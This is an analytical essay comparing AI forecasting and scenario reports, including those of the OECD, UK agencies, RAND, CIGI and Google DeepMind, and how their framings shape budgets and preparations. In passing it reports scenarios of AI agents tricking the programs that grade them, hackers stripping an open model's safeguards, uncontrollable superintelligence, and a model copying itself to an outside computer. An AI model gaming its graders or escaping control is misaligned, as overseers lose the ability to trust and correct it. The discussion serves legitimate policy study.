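The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, published its own scenarios in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses a single uncertainty, the rate of progress, to define four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It concludes that the evidence does not rule out any of the four, so the plausible range for 2030 runs from roughly the AI of 2025 to systems that broadly surpass people.

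For each scenario, Hobbs and colleagues scored AI from one to five in nine areas, including language, creativity, social interaction and physical manipulation. Separate scores can show AI improving unevenly, which a single measure of capability would hide. They also wrote two variants of each scenario. If progress continues, for instance, it might produce "forgetful AI" that cannot retain what it learns at work, or "digital-only AI" that is no use in a factory. The two variants of the fastest scenario are AGI and superintelligence.

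The scenarios drew mainly on published research, interviews with experts, and the usual foresight techniques. Trend extrapolation supplemented these to make the scenarios concrete and consistent. One of the extrapolated trends was the task time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For software tasks at a 50 per cent success rate, it had been doubling every seven months.

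Extrapolation makes a phrase such as "progress continues" specific. Suppose, for example, that an AI could reliably complete 20-minute tasks in October 2025, when Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. The end of 2030 is 62 months later. The starting point and three of the rates below are invented for illustration. Only the seven-month rate comes from the historical data.

| OECD scenario | What AI can do in 2030, according to Hobbs and colleagues | Illustrative doubling time | What a 20-minute task becomes |
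|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with substantial human support | None | 20 minutes |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | 14 months | 7 hours |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month | 7 months | 155 hours, about a working month |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks | 4 months | 15,000 hours, about eight working years |

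Depending on the rate assumed, extrapolation predicts either an assistant that can do a day's work or one that can complete a project lasting years, but it cannot show which rate will hold.

Much of the disagreement concerns scaling, which means improving AI by using larger models, more data and more computing power. The computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Five more years at that pace would require training runs about a thousand times larger. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the link between scale and performance is a pattern in past data, and theory only partly explains why it should last. Some researchers believe current systems depend heavily on memorising and blending their training data, in which case their performance may reach a limit. Others cite evidence that the best models reason to some degree. The experts the OECD consulted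 had little confidence that they could predict the outcome.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on the OECD's scenarios to discuss what AI might be able to do by 2030. Like the OECD, it concludes that progress could level off, continue at its current rate or accelerate sharply, and it does not choose a central forecast.

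This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the same people were involved. Hobbs and colleagues thank the safety report's writing team for its input and list Bengio among their outside experts. Another of those experts worked at the British AI Security Institute, which helped the Government Office for Science with its scenarios. The office also cites the safety report. The three documents are best read as the view of one well-informed community, and they would probably share its mistakes.

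The OECD and the British Government Office for Science differ on what continuing the trend would mean. In the OECD's version, AI in 2030 can do a month's work on a computer but still has trouble learning on the job and coping with messy real situations. In the British office's version, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks. The OECD also allows for a complete stall, which the British office leaves out. The eight months between the two cut-off dates, October 2025 and June 2026, may account for some of this. The Government Office for Science reports that the task time horizon for software rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase that implies a doubling about every three months. Doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of only about 40 minutes. Two endpoints give only a rough growth rate, but they show how much depends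 on which rate a scenario writer takes to be the trend.

### One government, two classifications

The two British approaches are logically compatible. The ministry describes how much people will use AI, while the office considers how capable it will become. Dependence on AI grows in all five of the office's scenarios, even Slow Burn, so the ministry's eighth trend holds in every one. For the same reason, the trend gives planners little help in deciding which scenario to prepare for.

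The three reports are harder to reconcile on timing, because those with longer time horizons describe less advanced AI. The ministry's view to 2055 describes better translation and self-coding software for games. Its view to 2040 treats superintelligence as an unlikely event. The office's view to 2030 includes a scenario in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything from 2029.

AI improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, so the publication dates explain part of the reversal, but not all of it. The office had written its first AI scenarios by 2023, before the ministry published its trends, and *GST 7* acknowledges contributions from both the office and the science ministry. The ministry's 2040 report appeared only three months before the office's new scenarios and still relied on the 2024 pathways. The two teams evidently had the chance to discuss their work, but they lacked a common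 structure into which the ministry could have put the office's results.

The reports also serve different readers. A warship ordered today may still be in service in 2055, so the ministry needs a broad picture that stays fairly stable from year to year. The office needs scenarios that a department can use on next year's policy, and it chose 2030 partly because anything tied to particular models would date too quickly. Each choice makes sense for its readers, but the longest-lived and most expensive purchases end up resting on the report with the least coverage of how AI might change.

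The Government Office for Science hopes its scenarios will become a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government. The obvious way for the ministry to use them would be to cross its own five pathways with the office's three trajectories. This would give 15 scenarios, fewer than the 32 the office began with in 2023. The ministry could then ask questions that it cannot answer from either document alone, such as whether a take-off would strengthen China's bloc or prevent it from forming.

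### The closure of an American foresight office

The United States left AI out of its scenarios and has since shut the office that wrote them. The Strategic Futures Group, part of the National Intelligence Council, prepared *Global Trends* every four years, and a new edition was due in 2025. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced the group's closure as part of a large reduction in her staff. Her office said the group had neglected its purpose and that its draft of the new edition broke professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda that ran counter to the president's national security priorities.

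Critics saw the closure as a way to suppress unwelcome findings. Earlier editions had warned about climate change, which the administration plays down, and about a pandemic years before COVID-19. Critics also argued that nobody else was likely to take over the work, because the rest of the intelligence system concentrates on immediate threats.

Outsiders could not judge the charge of poor analysis, because Gabbard's office did not release the draft with its announcement. But the official explanation also listed disagreement with the president's priorities as a fault. Governments commission long-term foresight largely to test whether their current priorities will hold up, and a team cannot do that if it has to agree with those priorities in advance.

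None of the stated reasons concerned AI, but the case is an example of the political pressure that Raskin and Swart blamed for the bias towards continuity. Analysts who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over an inconvenient forecast have a reason to prefer a trend that everyone already accepts. A sudden break in AI would be especially awkward to predict for a government that had based its economic plans on the technology's steady growth.

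The British teams have some protection against this. Both the ministry and the office state that their reports are not government policy. The office also leaves British government action out of its scenarios so that departments can use them to test their own policies, which also means that no scenario shows a minister's policy failing.

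## How do think tanks and AI developers classify AI?

Public bodies tend to leave open whether AGI will arrive. Several think tanks suppose that it will, or might soon, and ask how it would affect the balance of power between states. They seem to be planning for a break, but they often describe AGI as arriving through a steady trend.

### AGI as the end of a trend

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people "at most economically useful cognitive work". It concludes that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. The executive summary, printed in the Centre's publication of the same title, calls this range "one plausible scenario rather than a precise forecast".

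They draw part of their evidence from other people's forecasts, citing a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecasting website Metaculus, and a 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI, which distinguished between forecasts calculated from an explicit model and those based on judgement. The definitions differ slightly between these sources.

| Forecast | Early chance | Even odds |
|---|---|---|
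| Metaculus, late 2024 | 25% by 2027 | 2031 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 25% by the early 2030s | 2040s |
| Epoch AI, judgement-based, 2023 | 25% by 2030 | Mid-2040s |
| Epoch AI, model-based, 2023 | 8% by 2030 | 2080s |

Of these sources, only Metaculus gives AGI even odds of arriving before 2040. AGI could well arrive between 2030 and 2040, but most of the sources do not expect it that early. Negele and colleagues have a reason to lean towards the early end of that range, because forecasters keep shortening their estimates. In 2020 the Metaculus median was about 50 years away. The heads of AI companies expect AGI within two to five years, though they also have products to sell.

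Negele and colleagues then check whether anything is likely to stop progress first. Besides the rapid growth in computing power that the OECD described, they attribute progress to training data, whose volume has grown 3.6-fold a year since 2020, and to better algorithms, which halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. Electricity is the tightest constraint. AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity. Even so, they expect training runs about a thousand times larger than the biggest of 2025 to be possible before 2030. Developers had used most of the good text on the internet by late 2024, but have since found that models can learn from their own attempts at problems when a program can check the answers. Negele and colleagues find no single bottleneck that would make further rapid progress implausible.

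This check shows that developers can probably keep adding resources, but not that those resources will produce AGI. Negele and colleagues acknowledge the argument in the International AI Safety Report that AGI may require several fundamental changes of method, which could take much longer. The two framings are reversed here, because those who expect AGI soon rely on a trend continuing, while some doubters think AGI would require a break.

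*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the same connection. It opens by saying that AI systems "continue to progress at a steady pace" and adds that this trend has fed the forecasts of AGI. It then sets aside the question of whether or when AGI will emerge and examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China.

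### A plateau that still disrupts society

The Centre for Future Generations had earlier published *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios in which AGI was only one possibility. The five scenarios, each with two endings, vary the speed of AI progress and the number of leading organisations. The team says it began with 25 parameters and stopped updating the content in April 2025.

In the slowest scenario, Plateau, developers run out of good data, and synthetic data proves expensive and ineffective. AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them instead of mastering their tasks. Businesses take years to adopt AI, and investors lose interest. In 2027 the leading company bets on one last training run, with five times the computing power used for any earlier public model.

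The two endings depend on that run. In one, it brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and by 2029 most people regard AI as just another tool. In the other, it succeeds, and within four months a rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download. Hackers remove its safeguards, and automated attacks hit shops, logistics networks and local governments. One ending therefore includes a sudden advance, even though the scenario is named for a levelling-off. The centre also says "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because existing AI would change work and culture even if nobody improved it.

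The main assumption of the Plateau scenario weakened within months of publication. The scenario has progress levelling off by late 2026, but the British Government Office for Science reported in June 2026 that task time horizons were rising faster than before. The report, which the centre's own researchers helped to write with RAND Europe, found that learning from checkable problems had made a stall for lack of data less likely. It also repeated a concern from the scenario, that gains on those problems might not spread to the rest of the economy. For example, an AI trained to prepare American tax returns may be little use in other countries.

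### Scenarios that start from AGI

RAND in the United States took a different approach from RAND Europe. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They define AGI more strictly than Negele and colleagues, as AI capable of any intellectual task that people can do. Their eight scenarios differ in who develops AGI and who gains power as a result.

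| | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading developer | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

One axis of this grid is a cause and the other is the outcome, whereas both axes of a conventional scenario grid are causes. The grid is useful mainly for working out what would have to be true for a given kind of development to lead to a given outcome. For example, a coalition of democracies could lead only if allies cooperated on chip exports and developers kept AGI under control.

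Technical progress does not vary across the eight scenarios. AGI fails to arrive in two of them, both times because people stop it, in one case through war. In no scenario do developers try to build AGI and find that they cannot. Pavel and colleagues say that they chose extreme outcomes over probable ones, and that their 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, may have left blind spots. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. BCG's researchers had considered similar possibilities and set AGI aside as a black swan.

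In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe its three variables. AI capability follows one of five paths to 2030, from a stall to superintelligence. People either can or cannot reliably control the systems. The leading developers number many, two or one. The combinations give 30 possible scenarios (5 × 2 × 3), from which the organisers chose five:

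- AI Stall, in which capability stays near its 2025 level
- Precarious Precipice, with advanced but controllable AI that falls short of AGI
- Hypercompetition, with two or more controllable superintelligences
- Hyperpower, with a single controllable superintelligence
- Rogue ASI, with one or more superintelligences that nobody can control

None of the five scenarios ends at AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota skipped that level because they consider it "highly transitory". They expect that once one system matches a human expert, its owner can run many copies at higher speed, and superintelligence follows almost at once. They therefore selected their scenarios on the basis of a strong forecast. Copies provide more labour, but AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which extra labour does not immediately create. The British Government Office for Science asked much the same question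 about the same target year, and in two of its scenarios AI matches most people in 2030 but has gone no further. An official who used only the Canadian set would not come across this possibility.

The organisers also merged the path on which progress slows with the one on which it stays fast. They reasoned that people living through a plateau could not know it would last, because a breakthrough might end it at any time, so governments would face similar decisions on both paths. By the same reasoning, a few years of slow progress would be poor evidence that AI had settled into a slow trend.

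Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall unlikely but give no odds for the other paths. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to prepare. They can make this argument without forecasting a break, as long as they don't rule one out.

### Continuous progress that may also explode

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has explained in detail why a trend and a break might coexist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the laboratory hopes to prevent severe harm from AGI, meaning a system that performs at least as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that such a system will exist by 2030, and they see no reason for progress to stop at the human level.

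They then make two assumptions that seem to conflict. The first, which they call "approximate continuity", is that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps. The second is that progress may accelerate in a runaway loop, in which AI automates research, producing more and better AI that automates more research.

The assumptions are consistent because they concern different rates. A standard rule of calculus connects them:

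*capability gained per year = capability gained per unit of input × units of input added per year*

Continuity limits sudden changes in the first term on the right, while acceleration is a rise in the second. Suppose again that a score rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in inputs, but that each tenfold increase takes half as long as the one before because AI does more of the work.

| Growth in inputs since the start | Time for the latest tenfold increase | Months since the start | Score gained |
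|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 24 months | 24 | 10 |
| 100 times | 12 months | 36 | 20 |
| 1,000 times | 6 months | 42 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 3 months | 45 | 40 |
| 100,000 times | 6 weeks | 46.5 | 50 |

The score climbs in equal steps when plotted against inputs, but becomes almost vertical near month 48 when plotted against time. In reality, a shortage of chips or power would flatten the curve at some point. Shah and colleagues accept that if AI reaches expert level in machine-learning research, there may well be "a large discontinuous jump with respect to time", and that their continuity assumption would still hold.

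The document therefore doesn't fit neatly with either the megatrend reports or the forecasts of a sudden break. It uses the word "continuity" but allows for faster change than any scenario from EY, Shell or BCG. Although it describes a runaway loop, it also claims that developers will see each new capability coming.

How reassuring that claim is depends on whether the reader plans by computing power or by calendar time. DeepMind decides how much computing power to use, so it can test a model after each increase, however little time has passed. Governments plan by calendar time. In the example, a parliament's two-year process for passing a law would span one row of the table if it began at the start, but all the later rows if it began at month 24. Shah and colleagues suggest that AI could speed up safety work too, but that helps only institutions that can hand much of their work to AI.

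Continuity also suits a company that releases a series of ever more capable models, because it implies that the company can find problems along the way. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they rely heavily on this assumption. They say that if AI went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they would very probably have missed some major problem.

The phrase "research effort" is a weak point in their definition. Outsiders can count chips and data without knowing what a model can do. But once AI does the research, the amount of effective effort depends on how capable the AI is. A sudden improvement in AI's research ability would then count as a sudden increase in inputs, so the relation between inputs and capability could look smooth even if capability jumped. The assumption can be tested while people do most of the research, but it becomes harder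 to test once AI does, which is when it matters most.

### DeepMind's arguments for continuity

Shah and colleagues begin with other technologies, where large jumps are rare once many people are working on improvements. They attribute this to how research divides into smaller problems. If all the problems must be solved before a product improves, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress on one can substitute for progress on another, many contributions add up to the total, and a single success changes it little. For example, if 100 teams each supply 1 per cent of a year's progress, a team that achieves ten times its usual share raises the total by only 9 per cent. Researchers also tend to take the easiest gains first, which makes a late leap less likely. The argument is weaker for a new method that replaces the whole set of problems, and Shah and colleagues say they would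 have to rethink their approach if one emerged.

They also note that AI's scores, averaged over many tasks, rise fairly predictably with computing power. One study they cite used a twentieth of a model's computing power to predict its average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point. But another, which made predictions across a tenfold increase in computing power, found errors of up to 20 percentage points on broad tests, the difference between scoring 60 and 80 per cent.

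Performance on individual tasks is less regular. Researchers use *emergence* for abilities that small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which accuracy jumped from the level of guessing to more than 90 per cent from one model to the next, and found only a few. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen because it misled language models. In both cases, training computation had grown roughly tenfold or more between the models compared, so intermediate models might have shown a gradual rise.

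Some jumps also come from how researchers score answers. If an answer has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time produces a perfect answer in 11 per cent of attempts (0.8 to the tenth power). At 95 per cent per step the figure is 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 90 per cent, so steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden jump in the overall score. Shah and colleagues are careful not to rely too heavily on this explanation, because users care whether the whole answer is right and analysts often identify the smoother measure only after the jump has surprised them.

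Finally, they consider reasons why future AI might differ from past AI, and find most of them weak. The one they find most compelling is that a model might reach a threshold of coherent reasoning that unlocks many different abilities "all at once". They concede that there is a precedent, since asking a model to reason step by step helps only once the model is large enough. They answer that performance with this technique still rises smoothly with size when averaged over many tasks, and that other fields also have thresholds but few jumps. The second point repeats their opening argument about other technologies, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that AI resembles those technologies.

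They also concede that techniques discovered after a model's release could make it more capable without changing the computing power used in training. If outsiders found a cheap way to get much more out of a widely used model, millions of people could suddenly gain new capabilities that had not been tested for safety.

Their conclusion is narrower than "continuity" suggests, because it allows for jumps that are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model that suddenly excels at one task will usually lack some other ability that a dangerous plan requires. The evidence supports this reasonably well for the kind of models available up to early 2025, but it is of very little use for predicting how fast the inputs will grow.

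### Ordinary on average, extreme at the edges

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), Makrehchi, an engineer at Ontario Tech University, combines the framings in another way. The paper compares AI with nuclear weapons for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects, and with personal computers, the internet and smartphones for its pattern of spread. Makrehchi describes AI as "neither a singular break nor merely incremental progress", with predictable median effects but "singularity-class tail risks", and argues that people should ask where AI stands on both curves instead of which curve is right.

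Such a claim can be a substantive position. Two investments may have the same typical return while only one of them can bankrupt its owner. Saying that AI resembles the riskier investment means rejecting both the view that a break is the most likely outcome and the view that the chance of one is too small to matter. Rejecting the first view puts Makrehchi close to writers who regard AI as a normal technology, while rejecting the second separates Makrehchi from the less worried among them.

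Makrehchi sometimes uses "median" to mean the typical use of AI today, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service bot, and at other times seems to mean the typical course that the future might take. The difference matters because a low share of dangerous uses does not imply a low chance of disaster. If people used AI a billion times a day and one use in a million were extreme, the median use would be ordinary, but there would still be a thousand extreme uses every day.

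A similar gap appears in Makrehchi's argument that none of seven past upheavals, from writing to the internet, was a true singularity, because institutions eventually absorbed them all. The list includes the Industrial Revolution, which Makrehchi says "broke pre-modern growth ceilings". That was a lasting change in the growth trend, and so a break in the sense that matters to planners, even if societies adapted over the following century. The absence of past singularities is also weak evidence about how likely a first one is.

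Makrehchi cites scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's performance from its inputs, as evidence of continuity because they still hold. DeepMind's analysis shows that this is not enough, because the formulas could hold throughout a runaway acceleration, just as the score in the table rises by the same ten points at every step.

Makrehchi is least committal about how likely a break is. The paper proposes five tests for whether AI has left the ordinary path, but attaches no numbers to them and gives no probability or date for a break. Readers could accept the whole argument, disagree widely about the odds, and still write very different budgets.

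## How does the framing change the preparations recommended?

The European Union's current seven-year budget runs from 2021 to 2027. Negele and colleagues quote a 2025 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who recalled that when governments negotiated this budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". By the time of the speech, the Commission expected this the following year. The officials who drew up the budget had little reason to set money aside for something they expected about 23 years after the budget ended.

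### From assumption to emergency

Assumptions about AI affect spending plans in steps. Planners start from a base case, the future they treat as normal, which determines how far ahead they look. A ministry that expects gradual change can plan for ten years, while one that expects AGI in three has little use for a forecast of year ten. The time horizon limits the budget, because planners consider funding a measure only if its benefits arrive within that period. If something happens that the budget did not cover, officials have to treat it as an emergency and find extra money or special powers.

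Suppose a country has five million office workers, and its employment ministry expects AI to displace 1 per cent of them each year. Retraining those 50,000 people at 2,000 euros each would cost 100 million euros a year. If AI displaced 10 per cent in a single year, the ministry would need a billion euros and would have to ask parliament for the other 900 million. A ministry that had instead planned for a sudden loss of jobs might already have a law that starts payments automatically when unemployment rises.

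Emergencies are especially difficult for the European Union because many of its decisions about money need every government's consent. Negele and colleagues recall that Hungary's veto delayed an 18 billion euro aid package for Ukraine and forced the other members to improvise. The same rule could hold up tax incentives for AI researchers or faster spending on computing power.

### What the reports recommend

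EY advises managers to look for no-regret moves, measures worth taking in every scenario considered. It also recommends "future-back" planning, in which managers imagine several places their company might end up and work backwards from each to the investments it needs today. For the first stage of its own AI programme, it suggests targets such as 70 per cent of employees using AI tools, a 30 per cent cut in the time processes take, and a return of more than 150 per cent on pilot projects.

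Which moves are free of regret depends on the scenarios the team has written. A firm that retrains its analysts to supervise AI would do well in EY's futures, because people still supervise AI in all of them. In BCG's AI Abundance scenario, where some companies have no employees, the firm could lose much of its investment in retraining.

The Government Office for Science asks each department to work out what a scenario would mean for its own area. Officials can then check how a policy would perform and how they might adapt it. The office also suggests using the scenarios for contingency plans and early warnings. Hobbs and colleagues give the more general advice to consider the full range of paths to 2030, including one in which progress stalls, which broadens officials' attention but does not help them divide a budget.

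Negele and colleagues want the Commission to start with an AGI Preparedness Report, ideally finished within six months and modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The new report's lead author would need political standing and technical credibility, and could hire a small team at salaries close to those in industry. They contrast this report, which would set out who should do what and by when, with the EU's annual Strategic Foresight Report, which covers broad trends over 10 to 20 years and leaves more options open.

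Negele and colleagues anticipate the complaint that Europe has enough reports. A year after the Draghi report, EU institutions and governments had fully carried out only 43 of its 383 recommendations. Negele and colleagues reply that mistakes in this area would be expensive, because hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres might be wasted if the technology changed direction, and that Europe may not have time to correct its course. A fast study balances the risk of acting too late against the risk of buying the wrong things.

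Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use continuity to decide which dangers to work on. If capabilities grow smoothly with computing power and research effort, developers can estimate what the next few increases in scale will bring and prepare for that, leaving more powerful systems until later. For instance, they could improve how they detect misuse before models become much better at hacking, or strengthen the barriers around a model before it can copy itself to an outside computer.

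This plan can tolerate some surprises if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A surprise is too large if a model goes from failing at a task to doing it reliably in one step. A moderate jump still leaves some warning, because severe harm usually requires carrying out a complex plan reliably. Surprises must also be infrequent, because a company can handle an occasional one with a crash effort but cannot work that way all the time. Finally, they must be narrow enough that the model's weaknesses in other areas still limit what it can do.

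Shah and colleagues add that less predictable progress calls for wider safety margins, and that at some point protecting against every possible advance would cost too much. They do not put numbers on the three conditions, so outsiders would struggle to show that a company had exceeded them.

The table compares these recommendations with Makrehchi's recommendation. The last column is an inference about what could go wrong if the assumption fails.

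| Source | Assumption about AI | Period covered | Recommended preparation | Risk if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | Direction fairly predictable | No end date | No-regret moves, planned back from several futures | Money spent on roles that AI takes over |
| Government Office for Science | Pace uncertain | To 2030 | Stress tests of policy, contingency plans | Equal effort on unequal dangers |
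| Hobbs and colleagues | Pace uncertain, stall possible | To 2030 | Policies that consider the full range | Plans too general to help in any one future |
| Negele and colleagues | AGI plausible by 2030 to 2040, or earlier | The next decade | AGI Preparedness Report within six months | Premature spending |
| Shah and colleagues | Smooth relative to inputs, possibly explosive over time | The next few increases in scale | Safety work on foreseeable capabilities | No defence against an unforeseen one |
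| Makrehchi | Ordinary in typical uses, extreme at the edges | None given | Ordinary regulation for most uses; audits, staged release and off-switches for extreme ones | Dangerous uses treated as ordinary |

### Does the framing cause the recommendation?

An institution's role could explain much of this table, since each group recommends the kind of action that its readers or employer can take. EY and the Government Office for Science classify AI differently, but both tell their readers to check decisions against several futures, as foresight teams usually recommend. Negele and colleagues want a political study, while DeepMind's researchers want to test models, though both groups find AGI plausible around 2030.

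The framing affects the subject and deadline of the recommended preparations more than their form. A think tank in Brussels might propose a high-level report on almost anything, but it would be unlikely to ask for one on AGI within six months if it expected AGI in 2070.

A fairer test would be an institution that changed its view of AI while its role stayed the same. The European Commission comes close. It now expects AI with human-like reasoning more than twenty years earlier than it once did, but its spending has changed much less. According to Negele and colleagues, its plan to raise 200 billion euros for AI relied mainly on private investors, with about 7 billion in new public money committed by late 2025. But the Commission cannot freely rewrite a seven-year budget, so the budget for 2028 to 2034 will be better evidence.

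Experiments can separate the two explanations more clearly, because researchers can change the scenario while a person's job stays the same. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) asked business students to estimate ranges for uncertain quantities. People usually make such ranges too narrow, but the students' ranges widened after they worked with scenarios. Schoemaker argues that scenarios use one mental error to offset another, because detail makes a story seem more credible and this weakens people's excessive confidence in their first guess.

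In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) asked freight transport specialists, rather than students, to judge possible infrastructure investments before and after considering them in a scenario. As expected, a single scenario led them to favour an investment that was useful in that scenario and to doubt one that was not. Using several scenarios made them prefer more flexible investments. It did not generally make them less confident, although Schoemaker's results might suggest that it would.

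Framing can therefore change a recommendation even when the adviser's role stays the same. This also makes the choice of scenarios more important, because an official who reads only about a take-off will probably favour different measures from a colleague who reads only about a plateau, and neither may notice the influence. Both studies measured what people thought, not whether their decisions turned out well, and neither concerned AI. Officials who know little about AI may be easier to sway than the freight specialists, who knew their subject.

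### When preparation pays

Suppose a sudden advance in AI would cost a country 2 billion euros, and spending 20 million on preparation would remove a quarter of that loss. The preparation would save 500 million if the break happened and nothing if it did not. Since 4 per cent of 500 million is 20 million, the preparation is worth its cost on average if the chance of a break is above 4 per cent.

*break-even chance = (cost − benefit received in every future) ÷ loss prevented if the break happens*

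| Measure | Cost | Benefit in every future | Loss prevented in a break | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency plan | 20 million | None | 500 million | 4% |
| The same plan, also useful in other crises | 20 million | 12 million | 500 million | 1.6% |
| Large building programme | 300 million | None | 1 billion | 30% |
| No-regret move | 20 million | 25 million | Any amount | None needed |

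Someone who puts the chance of a break at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 60 per cent should both pay for the contingency plan. They will disagree about the building programme, where the difference between their estimates changes the decision. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that a 5 per cent chance of AGI obliges governments to prepare, but whether it does depends on the price. If the contingency plan cost 30 million, the chance of a break would have to be at least 6 per cent to justify it.

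Negele and colleagues argue that preparing for fast progress builds abilities that stay valuable if progress is slow, whereas preparing only for slow progress leaves Europe exposed. The second row of the table describes this case. The argument applies well to hiring technical staff or learning to make decisions faster, since governments need both in any crisis. It applies less well to giant data centres, and Negele and colleagues themselves ask how Europe could avoid wasting money if AGI does not arrive quickly.

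The time horizon can change whether the plan seems worth its cost. If the chance of a break is 1 per cent a year and the plan stays useful for ten years, a finance ministry that counts only next year's benefits would compare an expected saving of 5 million with a cost of 20 million and reject the plan. It could do the same every year for a decade. Over the full ten years, however, the chance of a break is nearly 10 per cent and the expected saving is about 48 million.

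The size of the loss is also a guess. If a break cost 500 million instead of 2 billion, the contingency plan would be worth its cost only if the chance of a break were at least 16 per cent. If it cost 8 billion, 1 per cent would be enough. Averages are a poor guide to disasters a country could not recover from, and a cautious government would pay to avoid those even when the chance was below the break-even point.

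### Should scenario writers give odds?

Neither the Government Office for Science nor the OECD's team gives probabilities for its scenarios. The office says that estimating them is outside the scope of its work, and argues that policymakers face "deep uncertainty", in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and which they cannot remove by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues at the OECD also consider the path of AI too uncertain to assign probabilities, and the experts they consulted disagreed widely. Some found superintelligence by 2030 plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even within several decades.

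Assigning probabilities to the scenarios is also technically difficult. The office's scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and it expects the real future to contain elements of each, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 per cent. The OECD's four scenarios do not cover every possibility; for example, Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. A story as detailed as the office's Take-Off scenario has almost no chance of coming true in every detail.

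These are good reasons not to assign a probability to a story, but weaker reasons to withhold probabilities altogether. The office's three trajectories describe different levels of AI ability in 2030, and forecasters could give odds for each level. They could also estimate the chance of one observable event, such as an AI that reliably completes month-long software projects by the end of 2028. An official considering the contingency plan need only judge whether the chance is above or below 4 per cent. An official who refuses the 20 million without making that judgement is still acting as if the chance were below 4 per cent.

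Both reports also express likelihood in words. One of the office's key findings is that AI will "likely" perform a broader range of professional tasks by 2030. Near the end of their paper, Hobbs and colleagues report that the performance their experts expected in 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. A minister who reads only the summary will see four scenarios described as plausible but won't learn that the experts leaned towards the middle two.

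Published odds could do harm if used carelessly. A department that saw a 3 per cent chance of a take-off might stop discussing it, even though that chance would justify the version of the contingency plan that is useful in other crises. Scenario writers could reduce this risk by giving a range of odds for each level of AI and letting departments compare that range with the break-even chances of their own measures.

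### Waiting for a trigger

A government can also prepare a measure and put it into effect only after a trigger, an observable event agreed in advance. Suppose the chance of a break is 10 per cent, and that paying for the contingency plan at once costs 20 million and saves 50 million on average, a net gain of 30 million. Suppose also that a trigger would fire in time before 80 per cent of breaks, and would give a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where no break occurs. Waiting for the trigger then has an average net gain of about 37 million, because the government usually avoids spending the 20 million. If the trigger caught only half of all breaks, the gain would fall to 22 million, and paying at once would be better. In this example, a trigger has to catch about two-thirds of breaks to be worth waiting for.

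Makrehchi's five tests for a break are possible starting points for triggers.

| Test | Sign of an ordinary path | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple scaling formulas keep predicting performance | Predictions fail abruptly in many fields |
| Self-improvement | People oversee the improvement of AI | AI materially improves its own training, testing or use without human oversight |
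| Governance | Audits, adversarial testing and incident reports reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data remain limits | Synthetic data and abundant computing power remove the limits |
| Social absorption | Labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

To turn one of these tests into a trigger, a government would have to add a number, someone to measure it, and an action to take. Makrehchi lists actions, including independent audits, staged release and off-switches, but ties them to extreme uses of AI instead of to the tests.

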